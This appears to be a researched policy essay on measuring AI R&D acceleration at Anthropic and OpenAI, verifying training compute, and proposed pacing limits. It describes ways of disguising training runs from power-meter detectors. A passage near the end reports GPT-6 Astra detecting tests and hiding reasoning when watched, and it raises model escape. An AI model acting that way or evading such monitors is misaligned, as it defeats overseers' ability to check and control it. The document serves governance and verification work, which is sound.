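With compute unchanged, a labour speedup of 2.83 makes R&D about 1.77 times as fast, and a labour speedup of about 3.5 would double its speed. Other estimates of labour speedup were much lower. In early 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6. Even if all research labour had sped up that much, the formula would give a speedup of only 1.3 for R&D as a whole.

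The second term matters because Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI, and growth in compute does not count towards it. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. R&D would then be about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling, so the company would only just reach its threshold.

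### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, started instead with how fast Anthropic's models had improved. METR saw scores for internal models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute, spending on running agents, and records crediting progress to particular staff. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews did not cover some of the most sensitive topics. thezvi reports that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases. METR does not accept payment for such work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

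The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they used to in two.

METR's overall judgement is more cautious than that interval. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Scripps News reports some disagreement within METR's team.

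METR estimates that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. According to CNA, METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

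Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report, which was about 100 pages long. The company cut the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary. The published case relies heavily on the index, but METR also based its conclusions on evidence it could not show.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls, people using the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and individual productivity gains differ from the gain for the company as a whole.

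Earlier research supports caution about self-reported speedups. In the METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had actually slowed them by about 20 per cent. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In another survey, by METR (2026), which asked about speed and value separately, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

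### A higher rate or a single jump

Anthropic had been more conservative about AI's contribution. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling, and in September the company still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

These statements conflict with METR's study less than they seem to. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end, so the study does not settle whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thinks the report and Anthropic's safety policy together show that the company has already crossed its threshold for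 "dramatic acceleration".

A single jump could also explain part of the data. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds 9 points at once. The index then rises by 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, but by 10 again the year after. Someone who took 19 points for the new steady rate would overestimate the following year's rise by 9 points.

Thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with little change in the rate otherwise, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR's data included three recent unreleased models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, and their scores continued the faster rise. These models make a single jump less likely, but all three came from one company within about four months. They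 may share methods or a base model, which would make them less than three independent pieces of evidence.

The comparison also depends on the earlier period. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. This fits nostalgebraist's observation that Anthropic sped up later than OpenAI and was catching up, so a doubling at Anthropic does not imply a doubling at the frontier.

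The choice of tests also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, where mathematics drives more of the progress at the top. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because coding and agent skills matter more for speeding up AI research. But METR warns that this index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to verify.

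### What agents achieve on a budget

Another approach is to give AI systems and people the same research problem and compare their results. In July, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on budgets below the horizon, and the person on budgets above it. The budget includes labour, the cost of running the agent and the compute for experiments, so an agent can't look cheap while using huge amounts of compute.

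An agent that beats a person when each has a budget of $1,000 may not do so at $2,000, even though a company could run the agent twice. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, leaving few for a second run. A person is slower but can reach higher, and so can keep picking as the budget grows.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small model on eight chips. With human work priced at $150 an hour, each further 1 per cent of speed costs about $2,500, though this estimate is very rough. METR then ran agents starting from the 78th record, and in most cases spent far more on experiments than on the agents.

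According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. By comparison, METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of work into the speedrun. Repeat tests showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but described most as adjustments to settings.

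The small horizons METR found in July are compatible with a large effect of AI at Anthropic in October. METR tested agents working alone, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and the company had stronger models by October. Many of the easy improvements in the speedrun had also already been made. METR expects the measure to stop working once agents are better value than people at every budget. If agents reached that point across frontier AI R&D, it would amount to full automation by many definitions.

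A later paper, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tests research judgement separately from coding. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried them out for every model. Twenty-four human experts had the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip, and the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks was the baseline. A model that reaches the best expert's score in 20 hours instead of 40 gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

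The same experiments give two different speeds. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how soon they reached them, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can hold if each further improvement is harder to find, because a model can then reach the expert's result much sooner without getting much beyond it. A developer could therefore report either a dramatic acceleration in research ability or none, depending on which measure it chose. The tasks also have quick feedback and easily checked results, which much frontier research lacks.

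### Measures a company could collect regularly

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, of which five bear on the rate of progress:

- AI systems' scores on research tasks, such as replicating a paper or choosing which idea to test.
- The performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks.
- The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, both in training and in use.
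- Staff estimates of their own gains in productivity, broken down by team and type of work.
- The number of researchers and how widely their performance varies, since good AI tools might help some people much more than others.

Comparing people with and without AI comes closest to measuring uplift directly, but it is expensive, and results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ. The fall in required compute tracks progress most directly, but published estimates range from under 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

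Chan and colleagues would also compare safety research with capabilities research. If AI doubled the speed of both, safety researchers would complete as much work per new model as before. If it doubled the speed of capabilities research alone, they would complete half as much. Several of the proposed measures could show the difference, because companies can break them down by team or task.

Other measures in the list track how much research is automated, such as the share of R&D spending that goes to compute and how a company divides its compute between research activities. A change in either may show that AI is taking over work, but it is weak evidence of how fast the work is going.

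Most of these numbers are not tied to a limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says it is difficult to decide what value of such a metric means excessive risk, and that Anthropic has reported figures on productivity and AI's role in development without proposing thresholds at which they would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling applies to the overall pace attributable to AI, which is much harder to measure than code output or the share of work Claude leads.

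### The five test cases

The table compares a count of the work that AI does with the rise in a company's capability scores, including those of internal models.

| Case | Share of research done by AI | Rise in the company's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Better method | No change from the method itself | Nothing until a stronger model exists, then the gain |
| Better post-training | A rise only if staff give the better model more work | The gain |
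| Wasted run | Possibly a rise, if agents did much of the work | Nothing |
| Model kept in-house | A rise when staff hand work over to it | The gain, once the company tests the model |
| Copied model | A rise only if the company uses the copy for research | A large jump |

The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of pace. A company could speed up without any change in the share if its researchers found a much better method by themselves. The share would also rise without any progress if agents wrote a great deal of code for a training run that failed.

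Measuring the speed of research inside the laboratories is mainly useful as an early warning. Capability scores show an acceleration only after it has produced a better model, which is why METR calls them a lagging measure. Weeks or months before that, a company can see that its staff are handing more work to a new in-house model, while the model they are building with its help is still in training.

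## What outsiders can check

Companies produce most of the figures for training compute, prediction loss and research automation, so a limit on any of these would depend on whether someone else could check the figures. Verification gives a second party justified confidence in a claim without having to trust whoever made it. For example, a regulator can begin to verify a company's reported training compute by comparing it with the company's chip purchases and electricity use.

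### Who needs to be convinced

A government enforcing a domestic rule can demand records, question staff and punish lies. AI Futures Project thinks that if the penalties were harsh, interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check how American companies divide their compute. It would still prefer auditors with access similar to an employee's.

Companies that make a pact with each other have none of these powers. Because they compete, they also can't open their data centres to one another, so they would need an outsider to inspect all of them and report only whether each had kept to the pact.

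Verification is hardest between rival states, because a government might help its own companies hide a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the United States might not need an agreement with its rivals if export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead. The United States could then control frontier development through domestic regulation, at least in the short term.

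In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that would work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. An inspector would have to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, and that no undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres. Checking declarations alone would miss a developer that truthfully declared one training run and conducted a larger one elsewhere.

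### Chips, satellite images and electricity

The least intrusive check is to count chips. Because few companies supply them, sales records show roughly how much computing each buyer could do. A registry of owners and locations would keep the count current when chips changed hands, and would reveal little beyond the size of each company's stock. Inspectors would still have to find chips sold before the registry existed. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through mandatory reporting, intelligence work and challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site it suspects.

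The draft agreement would also ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about five years to perform. A chip count can therefore rule out very large runs at small sites, but it can't show what the chips at a large site are doing.

Satellite images can help inspectors find large data centres. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to more robust methods.

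Electricity use is more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. Serving users has no regular cycle like this because the mix of requests changes constantly.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that uses a technique from sonar to track this rhythm as it drifts. It needs only a meter on the building's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

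The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 per cent, so a disguised run would achieve only what an open one could with roughly a quarter to a half of the compute.

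Even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms when the meter runs all the time. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an inspector who judged each separately would get about three false alarms a day from a site that only served users. The day-long test lowers the rate to 0.1 per cent, or about one false alarm every ten days across a hundred sites. Inspectors would need a way to follow up an alarm without treating it as proof.

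All of these results come from simulated power data, not from a real data centre. The meter responds to any regular cycle of the right kind, so some work other than training can trigger it. It reveals little about a model's design, but it shows when a company trains and at roughly what scale.

### Records of what the chips did

Chips continuously record their own power use, temperature and data traffic. These records take almost no effort to collect, but the operator's software reads them and passes them on, so an inspector can't rely on them alone if the operator might falsify them.

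Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested an alternative that an auditor could own, a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 open-weight models in training and in use, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using five seconds of data, their program told training, use and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The strongest version of the detector still caught at least 98 per cent of the disguised training.

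These measurements come from real hardware, which makes them better evidence than a simulation. But the largest model had only 21 billion parameters, and the measurements were made on one chip, not in a data centre with 100,000. An auditor would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking an operator's declarations against the current its chips draw.

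Network taps, which copy the data that chips send to one another, would give an auditor more detail to compare with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Taps also carry far more sensitive information than power meters, so the analysis would have to take place somewhere secure.

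### Attestation by the chips

An attestation is a statement about the software a chip is running. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. In principle, an auditor could learn which program ran, and for how long, without seeing the model or its data.

Some of the security features that on-chip methods need are already common because they protect ordinary customers from hackers. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any they considered. But the auditor has to trust the chip. A rival state would want to be sure that the manufacturer had not built in a hidden weakness. That would require openly vetted designs and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Manufacturers would then have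 to adopt those designs, and companies might have to replace insecure chips they already own. A domestic regulator that trusts the manufacturer could probably use a simpler version much sooner.

### Re-running part of a training run

Another way to check a training run is to repeat some of it. The developer keeps its checkpoints, along with the code and data it used between them. An auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the checkpoint at the end.

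If 50 of a record's 1,000 intervals are false, an auditor who repeats 60 randomly chosen intervals has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 6 per cent of the original compute. If only one interval is false, the chance drops to 6 per cent, so the method is much better at catching widespread falsification than isolated cases.

The auditor must also check that the declared runs account for all the work the chips could have done, which depends on an uncertain estimate of achievable utilisation. If the chips could have reached 35 per cent utilisation but the developer declares 25, almost 30 per cent of the site's potential output is unexplained, and the auditor can't tell whether the developer wasted it or used it for something else. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of achievable utilisation among the open research problems, along with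 ways to recognise records constructed to deceive an auditor.

Checking a computation by re-running it exposes the weights, code and data. The working paper therefore proposes using small computing clusters that both sides can inspect and guard. Someone would first have to build these clusters, and the whole method remains a proposal for frontier-scale training.

### Staff and whistleblowers

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, and they can reveal hidden data centres as well as false records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. A programme could protect trade secrets by letting staff report only certain violations, and only to an inspector.

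Whether insiders report a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 18 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of how likely each person is to report, and loyalty within a team or fear of punishment could lower that chance for everyone at once.

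Staff who share information with outsiders need protection from their employers and, under an agreement between states, from their governments. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the firings, justified or not, may discourage others from talking to outsiders.

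### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works at the company and can combine several of these methods by reading records, testing models and questioning staff. METR relied on this kind of access for its heavily redacted study of Anthropic's pace.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators employee-level access and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. But in early negotiations both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, and they were still seeking it on 5 October, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

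Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start with less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing biological and chemical risks, needs approval before it publishes.

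Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Checking a limit on compute would require this information, so the public would have to rely on evaluators' conclusions. METR's access as an evaluator excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter because the usual formula for training compute requires the number of active parameters. If Anthropic counts that number as architecture, METR would have to estimate compute from hardware records instead.

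OpenAI's programme, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out on 16 November, is narrower. Its four assessors have separate tasks:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
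- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on their task, the assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can't read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

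Thezvi welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments or measures how fast its models are improving. Apollo did win the right to explain publicly what it could not assess. For example, it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something Apollo learned from staff.

Evaluators may also lack independence, since both companies choose who examines them. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. METR takes no payment for these assessments and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In the May review that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, METR also wrote that the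 company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He contrasts METR's team with the large groups of resident examiners at big banks. His objection is stronger for a general safety audit than for a limit on one number, such as training compute. Six people could plausibly trace that number through a company's records, but they would struggle to confirm that the records were complete. Anthropic also grants this access voluntarily, so the arrangement can't yet support a rule that a company might want to escape.

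### Telling one activity from another

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of the training run producing text, as it does for customers. Serving customers can also generate training data, so the AI Futures Project would combine a minimum share of compute for customers with promises not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. An auditor could check these promises only in the training records, because the chips' power use does not show where a company's data will go.

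A limit on the size of each run requires auditors to know where one run ends and another begins. Ten jobs of 10²⁵ FLOP might be ten separate experiments or ten stages of a single 10²⁶ FLOP run, and both could use the same chips and electricity. To distinguish them, auditors have to know which weights each job started from, because each stage of a single run continues from the weights the previous stage produced. Checkpoints would show this, and re-running a few stages would confirm it. A limit on a company's total research compute would avoid the problem, since all ten jobs would count either way.

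Hardware measurements don't help separate safety research from capability research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find the distinction very difficult, because companies know more than regulators do and most research probably mixes the two.

The group proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from any compute they count as safety research. Auditors would then only have to check that the work was public, rather than judge whether it was safety research. A company could still use that compute to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing their company's best methods, which could make the safety work less relevant, so the proposal allows some exceptions.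 Published advances could also speed up the rest of the industry.

### A secret test for a secret model

A shared limit on capability or prediction loss needs a test that developers can't prepare for. Developers don't want to share their weights, and the test's owner doesn't want to share the questions or text.

Rivals could reasonably reject OpenAI's code as a shared test, because one competitor owns it and could study it in advance. A neutral body could instead hold a large stock of private text and use a new part for each test, so that a leak would spoil only one test. If the loss per token had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens were independent, a test of a million tokens would measure the average loss with a standard error of about 0.0015. That is small compared with the range of 0.02 in which Pachocki expects the next major abilities. Tokens in real text are not independent,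 so the test would need more than a million tokens to reach that precision.

The body could also publish a hash of the text in advance. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters even one character. Companies could later use it to confirm that nobody had replaced passages to favour a competitor.

For a capability test, the evaluator can send tasks to a model on the company's own servers and receive only the answers. This protects the weights, but the company could record the tasks. Text used to measure prediction loss is exposed in the same way, because the model has to process it. The guarded clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for re-running training could protect both the weights and the test. The developer would supply the weights, the neutral body would supply the test, and only the score would leave the cluster. The cluster would not have to be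 huge, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Microsoft's, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a few dozen modern AI chips.

A score describes only the model the company chose to submit, so an inspector must also confirm that the company uses that model. The evaluator could record a hash of the tested weights, and attestations from the company's chips could show whether they had loaded weights with that hash. Without attestation, the inspector could sample the company's recorded outputs and try to reproduce them with the tested model. The same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware, so this check needs either a tolerance for small differences or a way to make the calculations repeat exactly.

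The prediction loss test applies to the base model, but the company uses a version that has since gone through post-training. The two have different weights and therefore different hashes, so the inspector would need the post-training records to connect them and would probably have to re-run part of the post-training.

### What each measure would take to check

| Measure | Who can observe it now | When | What a thorough check would expose |
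|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Anyone | On the day of release | Nothing new |
| Spending | Anyone, for the totals of listed companies | After each quarter | Strategy, if the company has to divide the total by purpose |
| Training compute | The developer and the evaluators it admits; others can only estimate | As a forecast before the run, then during it | The size and timing of runs; also weights, code and data if an auditor re-runs part of the training |
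| Algorithmic efficiency | The developer; others can estimate it from finished models | After experiments or finished runs | Training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets |
| Capability score | Anyone with the right tests, for released models; admitted evaluators, for internal ones | At checkpoints or after training, with a delay for testing | The abilities of unreleased models; also weights if the evaluator has to fine-tune the model independently |
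| Prediction loss | The developer | Throughout pretraining | The progress of unreleased base models; also the weights or test text unless both stay in a guarded cluster |
| Research automation | The developer and the evaluators it admits | Continuously, before the next model exists | Staff activity, internal tools and research plans |

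## How proposed limits would use these measures

### A cap on training runs

The strictest detailed proposal relies mainly on training compute. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The draft agreement treats new training runs according to their size:

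- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.

The upper threshold is a tenth of the EU's and about a thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP that David Sacks attributed to the leading models. It would rule out a new training run as large as the one for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and his co-authors set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

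The main objection to a fixed cap is that methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a run at the cap would match one of today's 10²⁷ FLOP runs in less than four years. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification, much as governments restrict work on nuclear and chemical weapons. This restriction has no numerical threshold, so officials would have to judge which research to prohibit. Much of that research would also be hard to detect. For example, the optimiser Muon, which developers later used in much larger models, came from runs far below 10²² FLOP.

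A small group could also exceed the lower limit, the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, without an inspector on site. The agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and at 40 per cent utilisation those chips would reach the threshold in about 18 days.

Scher and his co-authors accept that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They prefer this to even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and offer a version that countries could introduce in stages.

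### Shares of compute

In August 2026, AI Futures Project set out four options that the US government could impose on American companies alone. In the simplest, a pause that the group sees as a stopgap, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could still stockpile training data before the pause, and their researchers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

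Its next option requires companies to use at least, say, 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. It would start with a safety minimum of only 5 per cent, so that little would go wrong if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

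Anthropic's accounts show that at least 66 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Cutting that share to 5 per cent would reduce it about 13-fold. Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula for research speed implies that, with the same staff and AI help, capabilities work would slow to about a third of its former speed, or to a little over 40 per cent with the extra gains from safety research. Nobody has tested the formula on a cut this large.

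A limit set at a fixed share of a company's compute permits more research each year as the company grows. Anthropic's compute bill rose 3.8-fold in a year. If its compute grew that fast, then after about two years 5 per cent of the total would match its entire 2026 research compute.

Under the group's proposal, auditors would test companies' internal models, perhaps with something like Epoch's index plus some private tests, and the government would raise the minimum shares if progress was too fast. Noise in the score would matter less than under a hard ceiling, because an error of a point or two would change next year's shares slightly instead of stopping a company's work.

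### Only older models for research

The group's third option, an alternative to the compute shares, would let companies use a model for AI research only from nine months after it finished training. That would allow at most four rounds of AI-assisted improvement in three years, compared with four to six a year under Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days.

The rule becomes stricter as progress accelerates. If models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest one. If they gain 28 points a year, it is 21 points behind. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might therefore accept the rule, since it would restrict developers little if they are right. Customers would probably also get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, so the public would see earlier what the models can do.

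This option needs only a date, but auditors would have to decide what counts as using a model for AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn this with practice. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless companies abused the exemptions. The rule would also have to specify whether further post-training restarts the nine-month wait. If it does not, a company could keep improving an old base model and use each new version immediately.

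### Ceilings on loss and on capability

Pachocki proposes that OpenAI and its rivals not go below an agreed prediction loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. His colleague Boaz Barak, quoted by thezvi, explains that clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at finding clever ideas. He argues that companies should not go through this loop faster than they can control the results.

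Pachocki eventually wants a framework for successive limits, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The first limit and the monitoring milestone are still undecided, and Reuters noted that the proposal does not say who would verify the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). These gaps matter as much as the choice of measure. If the milestone is too hard to reach, the ceiling halts improvements in pretraining indefinitely. The ceiling also does little to restrain companies if they can declare for themselves that they have reached the milestone.

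Because loss misses post-training, the limit would also depend on the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions but does not name.

Anthropic prefers to measure capabilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy adds safeguards as models reach specified capability and risk thresholds, according to Outlook India. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would make companies assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. He also proposed limits on the overall pace of development and on how fast AI may improve itself. Thezvi complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete alternative to prediction loss, but the company does have candidates. It used a capability index in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In September it published three measurements of its own pace, as El Colombiano's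 *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo de que su IA se desarrolle* reports. There is still no score at which every company would have to stop.

One advantage of a capability threshold is that the delay lasts only as long as the problem does. Rodriguez (2026) likes this logic but thinks today's safety tests are too weak to support it. Testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. She adds that a model has to exist before it can fail a test, and by then hackers could steal it, or it might try to escape. A lower threshold would leave more margin but would also stop some harmless models.

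Thresholds that each company sets for itself have not held up well under competition. Anthropic once promised to stop training at a certain level unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's rules also let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the company's tighter controls in August partly by early signs that Astra might reach its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. Rodriguez also notes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks.

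An older scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, would make one company's test result bind the others. In its weakest version, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In stronger versions, they agree in advance to pause together, they hire a single auditor and all pause if any model fails, or the law requires them to test and pause. The agreements between companies could violate antitrust law. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi points out.

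### Delays before release

Governments may find it easiest to make companies wait before they sell a new model. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, American regulation is heading this way, but such delays don't count as pacing because the companies' abilities keep growing. A rule that applies to every new model needs no capability score, and outsiders can see a breach on the day of release.

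The weakness of a release delay is that the company can use the model throughout. Under a nine-month limit on research use, customers can instead use a new model while the company's researchers wait. A release delay also denies defenders access, so the rule would work better if it gave them early access.

### Progress stored up behind a cap

A cap on large training runs does not necessarily stop companies from buying chips or finding better methods. Suppose a government freezes the size of runs for two years, while a company's computing power grows 4.4-fold a year, the usual growth rate of training compute, and its methods become three times as efficient each year. When the freeze ends, the company could start a run with about 174 times the effective compute of its last one (4.4² × 3²).

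The two years of delay would still have been useful if researchers had spent them on safety. But the company might then skip the intermediate models that people could have studied for warning signs and go straight to a far more capable one. A government could reduce this danger by ending the freeze gradually. Four increases of about 3.6-fold each would reach the same level, with time for tests after each one. Rodriguez describes a similar rule in which the ceiling on compute rises slowly from the start.

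How much progress builds up under a limit depends on its design. Scher and his colleagues would restrict research as well as training, so fewer new methods should accumulate. Setting minimum shares of computing for customers and safety keeps the chips in use, but a company could move them back to research soon after the rule ended. AI Futures Project expects the problem to be worse under a long international agreement, which could leave behind a lot of unused computing and cause a very fast takeoff if it collapsed. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against this, but considers it less important for a domestic rule, which would probably not last as long.

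### Early or late

The designs also differ in when they slow progress most. AI Futures Project forecasts that restricting research to older models would slow progress less than the compute shares would at lower levels of capability, and more at higher levels. The group prefers to slow progress later, when models are more dangerous but can also do more useful safety research.

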